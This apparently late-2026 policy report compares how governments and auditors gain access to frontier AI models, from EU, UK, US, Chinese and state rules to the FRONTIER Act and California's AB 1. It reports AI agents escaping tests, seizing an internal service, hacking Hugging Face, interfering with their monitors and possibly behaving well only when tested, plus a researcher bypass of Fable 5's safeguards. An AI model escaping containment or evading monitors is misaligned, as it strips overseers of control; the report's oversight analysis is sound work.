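| EU AI Act (law) and code of practice (voluntary) | The developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the AI Office or its experts | Before and after release | Yes, if the AI Office demands access | Nobody has to approve a release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Summaries, in some cases | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
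| UK AI Security Institute (agreement) | The institute | Before and after release | No | No | Some | No legal penalty |
| CAISI (agreement) | CAISI | Before and after release | No | No | Not at present | No legal penalty |
| White House framework (agreement) | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | No licensing power | Officials have not said | No legal penalty |
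| China's 2023 measures (law) | The developer or a firm it hires, then officials | Before a public launch | Yes | Yes | A list of registered services | The service cannot lawfully launch |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | An independent auditor | Every year | Yes | No | Yes | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed organisation | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Yes, for the largest developers | Only the Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Yes, with redactions | Civil penalty of up to $1 million a day |

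### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. No statute lets it demand access to a model, so it has to agree with each developer on which version it will test and for how long. Voluntary access can still be extensive. For example, Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards.

CAISI works in much the same way. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models since 2024, and both renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the new agreements cover research and testing before and after release. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.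 Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed.

According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, these agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot issue a subpoena or stop a release. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully decline the test and sell the model.

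None of the five had to sign, but signing gets a company free testing from people who may know more than it does about weapons or foreign hackers. The Next Web also suggests that developers would rather cooperate than face legislation, since several draft bills would give CAISI permanent legal authority and let it attach conditions to a release. If avoiding legislation is the main motive, companies will cooperate less when they think Congress is unlikely to act.

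The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

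The centre still publishes some work on methods. In November, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, asked the public to comment on a draft document in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" usually means how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Publishing methods lets other scientists judge whether the tests are good. But if CAISI keeps the results to itself, customers can't find out whether a model they use did badly on the tests.

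### The White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order behind the federal framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The tests it sets up cover hacking. Tests for other risks, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon, would have to take place under CAISI's agreements.

In the first step, the National Security Agency administers a set of classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials use them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies.

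If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. The government also helps choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system.

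The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so officials may see it well before the public does. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

When the time runs out, the developer may go ahead even if the testers haven't finished. This keeps a slow agency from holding up a harmless model. Carvao reports that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". But a tester who finds something alarming on day 29 can only try to persuade the company to wait. A deadline would be safer if officials could extend it after finding a specific danger, but nothing in the order's licensing clause suggests that they can.

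Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. The order gave agencies 60 days to act on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), and the administration had finished by 3 August. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that day, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework's text.

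It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order describes it as voluntary. Companies have reason to treat it as more than a request, because after the June export controls on Mythos and Fable, a developer considering refusal knows that officials have other ways to restrict its products.

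Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models, which make up most of the frontier, and the public would lose one of the few official testers that still publish results.

In September, Trump added a separate voluntary safety pact and asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the June order, arguing that the country should not have to take AI systems on trust.

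### Compulsory access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

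Those duties started on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can start by requesting documents. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

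Under the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, and AISI and CAISI cannot fine anybody.

The Commission's agreement with Anthropic suggests that officials can sometimes get access without these powers. The Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that the company would give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That was two months before the AI Office could demand access, though Anthropic knew those powers were coming.

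However, the Act does not require approval before release, and CSIS notes that it does not require third-party evaluation either. Developers can sign the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for a suitable evaluator and could not find one.

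The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model properly. But it leaves the protection weakest against new kinds of danger, where it is needed most, because hardly anybody yet knows how to test for them.

A signatory also sends the AI Office a report on each model, describing the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases the full version can arrive up to 15 working days later. Europeans might therefore be using a model before any official has read the full report. After release, signatories should give some independent researchers free access for further testing.

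Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office that they do so by other adequate means.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack, so the AI Office might have had no right to examine it, even if its powers had started a month earlier.

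### China's assessment before launch

China's is the only one of the seven arrangements under which a company normally needs officials to act before it can launch. Under the country's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

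The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a firm. Officials then review the filing and may test the service. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not how each one performed. A provider that launches without completing the process risks an order to suspend its service.

The assessment mainly covers content. A technical standard issued in 2024 listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as material that threatens state power or national unity. The others are discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. To pass one part of the assessment, the service had to answer at least 1,000 test questions, 90% of them acceptably.

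Some of these risks would concern any government. But the 31 risks are mostly about what a model tells its users, so a model that could break into company networks on its own might pass if it answered political questions correctly. Carvao writes that China's system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision, while American testing concentrates on security.

The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally without going through this process. China is the one country that makes companies wait for officials, but it does so only at public launch, and its test focuses on different dangers from the ones that worry AISI.

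### State laws on audits

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to bring in outsiders. Its law, SB 315, mandates annual audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to accounting firms, which check a company's financial records and risk their reputations when they approve them. The law also sets rules for what the auditor can see and for keeping and publishing the results.

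The audit takes place once a year, not at each release. A developer that launched a model every three months would launch four between audits. If the auditor found that the company had skipped its own safety tests on all four, the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty, but customers would already have been using some of the models for most of a year.

Two other states came close to adopting a similar rule. According to CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also began with such a requirement, which its sponsors removed after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, still contained one in mid-2026 but was not close to passing. A Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois may therefore be an exception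 for some time.

California has since focused on regulating auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 forbids anyone not on the state's new register of auditors from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

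There is some logic in agreeing on what a good audit involves before making audits compulsory, because otherwise companies can shop around for the least demanding auditor. California's approach guards against that, but by itself it gives no outsider access to anything. Illinois has the opposite problem, and has until 2028 to ensure that there are enough competent auditors. The developers its law covers are mostly Californian companies, so some of the auditors they hire may have to register in California.

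Virginia is further behind, and its law does not yet give anyone a right to examine a model. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of independent auditors by an existing or new agency and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, expects that Virginia's legislators could be considering a licensing bill in early 2027.

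### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

Members of Congress have been drafting national rules for AI oversight. A bipartisan discussion draft released around the start of June would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, has the most detailed text on outside access, but Congress has not passed it.

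The bill has two tiers. A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Every year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had complied with its own published safety framework. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems needed for the audit, although the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises or restrict note-taking. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

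A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same three years, would also need a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and precautions were good enough. The annual auditor is not asked to judge this, so a company that promises very little can pass every audit by keeping those promises.

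The bill gives "good enough" an unusual meaning. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. An assessor would therefore have to estimate the good a model might do as well as the harm. The assessor could approve a fairly dangerous model because they expected great medical advances, and it would be very hard to show that the estimate was wrong.

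The assessment would be continuous and would cover internal use, so it could reach models that no customer has seen. The organisation would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least once every six months. From there the timetable is tight:

- the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations
- the organisation has another seven days to say whether that is adequate
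- the Commerce Department gets the developer's formal response, with the organisation's opinion attached, within 30 days of the original report

Officials would receive the report without waiting for the company to edit it. This is an improvement on METR's review of Anthropic, where the company had a veto. The organisation would also have to describe any serious limits on what it was allowed to see. If it later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had gained new abilities, it would have seven days to report that.

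The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. The bill defines such incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, because it counts loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify.

A developer that refused access could owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A full year of refusal could cost up to $365 million, or about 22% of the average annual revenue of the smallest company in the top tier, so few companies would refuse. The federal attorney general could sue for the penalty and for an injunction, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

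The organisation could not stop a release. The developer could publish its safety report on the day it launched the model, and could launch without first answering an assessor's objections. The bill penalises a company for failing to respond to recommendations, but it does not clearly penalise a response that rejects them.

If the organisation thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could be prosecuted and imprisoned for up to ten years.

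The first order is provisional and lapses after at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the developer is free to continue. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the danger is imminent.

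The short deadlines put pressure on officials to prove their case, which seems fair when an order could cost a company billions of dollars. They would be harder to meet if the danger were subtle, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The bill would also make these orders the only way the federal government could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. A president could not use another power for that purpose, as critics might say the administration did with its export controls in June.

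If Congress had passed the bill in time for it to take effect on 1 January 2027, officials would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first licence, so assessments might start in mid-2028.

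## Can either model catch risks in training and testing?

Of those seven arrangements, only the FRONTIER Act would have outsiders assess a developer continuously, and Congress has not passed it. The others leave much of training and testing unwatched. Critics of prosecution say that lawsuits leave the same gap and that outside access would fill it. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. A model can cause serious harm before its release.
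2. Prosecutors act only after harm or a breach of the law.
3. Prosecutors learn what happened mainly from the company.
4. Some harms cannot be undone.

Prosecution can cover training and testing, although some critics conclude that it can't. Others conclude only that it comes too late and depends on what the company discloses. They are right about some incidents, but a check just before release has the same problems.

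### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. But the damage was modest, and the case for expecting worse depends mostly on developers' internal use of their models.

Apollo Research made that case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which starts by observing that companies first use their most advanced systems internally. Stix and colleagues worried most about two outcomes. In one, a company uses a misaligned model for AI research and loses control of it. The model might help write the training code for its successor, or the software that checks the successor for faults, so its own faults could spread to models that people trust more. In the other, a company that has automated most of its research gains so much power that governments can no longer restrain it, and nobody outside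 realises in time.

Both outcomes could develop even if a model is never released. California officials now worry about an extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Two cases of internal use offer some evidence for parts of this story, though neither comes close to a catastrophe. Agents at OpenAI have interfered with the systems meant to monitor them, and Anthropic's staff have used an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

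### The law does not have to wait for harm

Bonta's civil suit against OpenAI shows that a prosecutor can reach private testing. SB 53's rules on internal use also cover conduct before release.

Prosecutors need a breach before they can act, but legislators decide what counts as one. Police don't have to wait for a drunk driver to hit somebody, because driving drunk is itself an offence. If the law required developers to keep test agents off the internet, a developer would be in breach as soon as an agent reached the internet. Under that rule, an attorney general could have acted against OpenAI over the escape its staff saw around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

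Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A developer that publishes a vague safety framework and follows it could train a very dangerous model without breaking SB 53. The legislature could close this gap without giving outsiders any access.

### How prosecutors find out

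Even under a stricter law, an attorney general would still need to know that an agent had escaped. SB 53 provides one source besides the company by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Hugging Face could have filed a report when it discovered the attack, although it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

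But outsiders can report only what reaches them. If an agent takes over a service inside the company and affects nothing outside it, only employees see it. Bonta's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times is based on what he alleges the company itself admitted.

SB 53's confidential reports on internal use are less useful than they could be, because the California Legislature asked only for summaries of the company's own assessments. The state therefore learns about the dangers the company chose to look for, as the company describes them.

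Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. The law makes companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The complaint about disclosure is therefore strongest for incidents with no outside victim. Whistleblowers are the main exception, but they can report only what they have noticed, and when agents go undetected for months, there may be nobody who knows enough to report them.

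### Harms that cannot be undone

Late enforcement matters less when the damage is repairable, as it was when Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords. But if a thief copies an unreleased model's weights, the developer can't get every copy back, and if people die, a court can't reverse their deaths.

Supporters of prosecution can reply that deterrence works from the first day of training, whether or not anyone is watching. This is a good answer for harms that the company could pay for and would probably be made to pay for, but a poor one for catastrophes, for the reasons Shavell gave.

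Deterrence also depends on staff recognising the danger. If the OpenAI employees who let the hacking test continue in late June thought the security alert was minor, a penalty ten times as large might not have changed their advice. The threat of a lawsuit can still improve a company's preparations. A larger penalty might have led managers to set firm rules, months earlier, about when a test must stop.

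### A release check comes late too

By the time an evaluator examines a finished model, the developer has trained it, tested it and perhaps used it for months. A check at release would not have stopped the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

Such a check has a clear advantage over a lawsuit because nobody has to suspect anything first. An evaluator may find a bad tendency that the developer missed before any customer gets the model. How much this helps depends on whether the problem leaves a trace in the finished model.

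| Problem before release | Could tests of the finished model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Training accidentally rewards cheating | Often, if the model still cheats when tested |
| Agents escape from a test | Only indirectly, if the model tries to escape again |
| A misaligned model alters its successor's training | Perhaps, but the fault may be well hidden |
| A thief copies the model's weights | No |
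| A company uses an unreleased model to gain power | No |

Evaluators who could read the company's records would do better on several of these. They would still arrive after the event.

One improvement is to test earlier, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4. But a model keeps changing during training, so a test result from month two may be out of date by month four. Developers also run many experimental models that never become products, and someone has to decide which of those to test. Because of these difficulties, some Californian officials favour stationing evaluators inside the companies.

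### California's November report

The state's Government Operations Agency set out its proposals in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November report that Newsom ordered in September. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the federal AI safety institute.

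Under SB 53, each company largely writes its own safety rules. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead. It also recommends independent testing at every stage and a verified way for companies to contain their models and shut them down. The state would have the power of emergency shutdown and would be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

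These proposals answer two of the complaints about prosecution. Baseline standards would create duties that a company could breach during training, and verification at every stage would give the state information beyond the company's own account. The cap would go further by letting officials limit a kind of research because of what it might lead to, even if the company had broken no rule and nothing had gone wrong. To use it, officials would need good evidence about when automated research becomes dangerous.

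Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### AB 1 and embedded evaluators

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would turn much of the report into law. According to Mowshowitz, it would rewrite SB 53 and lower the computing threshold for covered models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same level.

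The strictest duties would apply only to large frontier developers. SB 53 defines these by revenue, whereas AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, would define them by research spending. This matters for internal use because a laboratory with a very capable model and no products may have almost no revenue but would still count as large under AB 1.

The state would assign embedded evaluators to these companies, much as American nuclear regulators post resident inspectors at power plants. A developer therefore could not choose a lenient evaluator, as it might choose a lenient auditor.

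The risks evaluators catch will depend on what they can see. To pick up OpenAI's early warnings, an evaluator would have needed to see the security alerts and the staff's messages about them while the test was running. Access to the model alone would not have been enough. An evaluator who had to request each document would also have needed to know that the alerts and messages existed.

All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before release. Newsweek reports that they would also have to address severe threats, such as recursive self-improvement. But developers would carry out the assessments themselves, and an assessment may come too late to prevent an accident in testing. A company has to test a model's hacking ability before it can assess the risk, and OpenAI's agents escaped during that kind of test.

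Under AB 1's 24-hour reporting limit, the state would have learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack at about the same time as the public, because OpenAI disclosed it a day after connecting the attack to its agents. Reports of earlier incidents would help more. If the bill's wider reporting duty covers incidents that stay inside a company, OpenAI would have had to report soon after 4 July, when a crash led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. Officials would then have had several days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

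The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury. That would bring far more dangers within the law, but the threshold would still be based on physical harm to people. A model that quietly copied itself to an outside computer might injure nobody, so the separate change to incident reporting may matter more for training and testing.

Newsweek reports that the bill's emergency orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. Suspending training would be much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that millions of people use. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually resume a paused run, and a mistaken order would mainly delay them and leave computers idle.

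Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over its tests, is one of AB 1's sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside backer of a bill rather than the legislator who writes it. He told Newsweek that the bill was "vitally needed to reinforce safety controls for frontier AI models". The other sponsors are two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author, so the bill starts with powerful support. Mowshowitz also strongly endorses it, although he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. He quotes several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who welcomed it.

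The same sponsors back a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources among research, customers and reducing risk. An independent party would have to verify the figures. Officials could learn from these reports that a company was putting far more computing power into automated research, which no test of a single model would reveal, but they would not learn that an agent had escaped.

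Neither bill is likely to take effect soon. The legislature returns on 4 January 2027, and Moses notes that new Californian laws usually start the following January, which for these bills would be January 2028. To move faster, legislators could add an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or use the state budget. Newsom said in early December that he would order officials to begin the administrative work before the bills pass, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The sponsors have reason to hurry, since Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

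### A failure in month two

Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 January to 30 June, starts using it internally on 1 July and plans to release it on 1 October. On 14 February, agents running on an early version escape from a test and steal passwords from another company. Nobody is hurt. An outside evaluator begins a 30-day release check on 1 September, and the developer's annual audit starts on 1 December.

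The table gives the earliest date each overseer would probably learn of the failure if the rules were like today's but with an embedded evaluator added. Where only the victim notices, the dates are based on the timing of the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and told the public the next day.

| Overseer | The developer's staff notice but tell no outsider | Only the victim notices | Nobody notices |
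|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator who sees alerts as they arrive | 14 February | About 21 February | Whenever the evaluator searches the right logs |
| Prosecutor | Never, unless someone speaks up | About 22 February | Never, unless new evidence appears |
| Release evaluator | 1 September, if the check covers company records | About 22 February, from the news | September, if the model misbehaves again |
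| Annual auditor | 1 December, from company records | About 22 February, from the news | December, if the auditor searches the logs |

When a victim notices the problem, the prosecutor is only a day behind the embedded evaluator and can demand evidence more than six months before the release check. The embedded evaluator's great advantage is in cases that the developer's staff know about but don't disclose.

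AB 1's reporting rule would reduce that advantage. If the staff recognised the escape on 14 February and obeyed the law, the Office of Emergency Services would know by the next day and could tell the attorney general. An embedded evaluator would then matter most at a company that broke the rule or underestimated what it had seen, as OpenAI's responders did in June.

The date also affects what anyone can do about the problem. By 14 February, the developer has completed about a quarter of the training run. If it finds that training has been rewarding the agents for tampering, it can correct the fault and continue. By 1 September, the run is finished, staff have used the model for two months, and the cheapest response is to patch the model without knowing whether the patch will work. Suppose the run cost $1 billion, spread evenly over six months. Starting again would waste about $250 million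 in February and the full $1 billion in September, so the developer would have much more reason to dispute a bad finding from the release evaluator.

However, an embedded evaluator could easily miss the failure in the last column. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts when it looked for incidents like this one. At 200 transcripts a day, one person would need more than 6,000 years to read them all, so evaluators would have to rely on automated searches and alerts. If they used only the developer's monitoring, neither they nor the company would notice an agent that disabled it. Evaluators would need to run their own searches, on logs that the agents could not alter.

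## What makes independent access hard to provide?

An evaluator who could search a developer's logs would also need the expertise to understand them. Few people have that expertise, and most of those who do already work for developers.

### Too few auditors

Illinois has until 2028 to find auditors for AI developers. Its law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence and share no financial interest with the developer, but it doesn't set up a licence, register or disciplinary board. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) therefore object that the state has ordered an audit by "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but haven't yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise,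 but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession developed.

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, made the same complaint, calling the audit rule "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, backed the bill.

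*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the best answer to the objection, which it calls weak. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal duty gives them a reason to. Their task is also fairly modest, since they only have to check whether a company followed its own published safety framework. An accounting firm that hired some specialists could probably do that.

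But a wider audit would need many more experts. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand.

Governments compete with private employers for experts in testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty".

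CAISI has about $15 million a year to spend, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. That consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI could afford at most about 43 experts if it spent nothing on computing. METR sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack and has placed six at Anthropic.

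Estimates of what CAISI needs depend on what the government wants it to do. IFP estimated the cost of a basic version and of one that could carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a larger centre with its own secure computing facilities. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for enough funding for compulsory vetting.

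| Version of CAISI | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Now | About $15 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Basic tests and standards (IFP) | $26 million |
| All its tasks under the AI Action Plan (IFP) | $84 million |
| Larger centre with secure computing (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Compulsory vetting (Sexton) | At least $100 million |

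These sums are small for a national government. IFP compares $84 million to the price of one F-35A fighter, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the national budget that Britain spends on AISI. Congress could provide the money quickly, but training experienced evaluators would take longer.

### No agreed pass mark

Evaluators also need to know what counts as a failure. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. She found that several of its duties depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defined, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wanted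 CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can happen without a standard. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards against hacking. In June, Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government considered this serious enough to impose export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

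Officials and Anthropic could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether Fable 5 had failed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that officials had grounds for concern, because Fable might pose a foreseeable risk to national security if attackers could easily get past its safeguards. Anthropic was asking how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do.

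Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale would at least have shown where the government and Anthropic disagreed. But companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government that relied on it would need to set the pass mark itself.

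### Payment and permission to publish

Many independent evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR gets early access and computing credits from developers, while groups without such relationships often can't get full access. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Even when an evaluator takes no fee, the fear of losing access can affect what it writes, as METR's researchers admitted after the Hugging Face attack.

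Sexton warns that private verifiers paid by developers could become "rubber stamps". One remedy is to pay auditors from a central fund, which economists have tested on factory inspections in India. Another is for the government to verify developers itself. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But Sexton thinks a president could then interfere more easily.

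Placing evaluators inside a company creates a different kind of dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed doing this across the industry, with access similar to that of a company's own risk staff. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who go to the staff drinks on Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AB 1 would reduce the risk by having the state assign the evaluators. The state could also move them between companies every year or two, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

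Amodei would let evaluators publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce. Khan suggests a better arrangement, in which the company files the full report confidentially with a regulator and someone independent settles disputes about what the public can see.

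### Protecting the model

Access could expose a model's weights to theft, so developers have good reason to be careful about granting it. The White House framework reportedly addresses this risk by holding models in high-security environments that log all access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that the developer's own employees might have only limited access during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, which few other arrangements do.

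Outside partners of both Anthropic and Meta have accidentally left hacking tests connected to the internet. In August 2026, news emerged that the testing firm Irregular had done this with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which then broke into another company's service. Evaluators could work on the developer's own servers instead, but OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's environment, so somebody still has to check that the test is isolated before it begins.

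Trade secrets may be easier to protect than companies fear, because more documents do not always make a better audit. Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. Interviewing people on the company's premises leaves less for competitors to steal than copying its archive.

### Short schedules and the cost of delay

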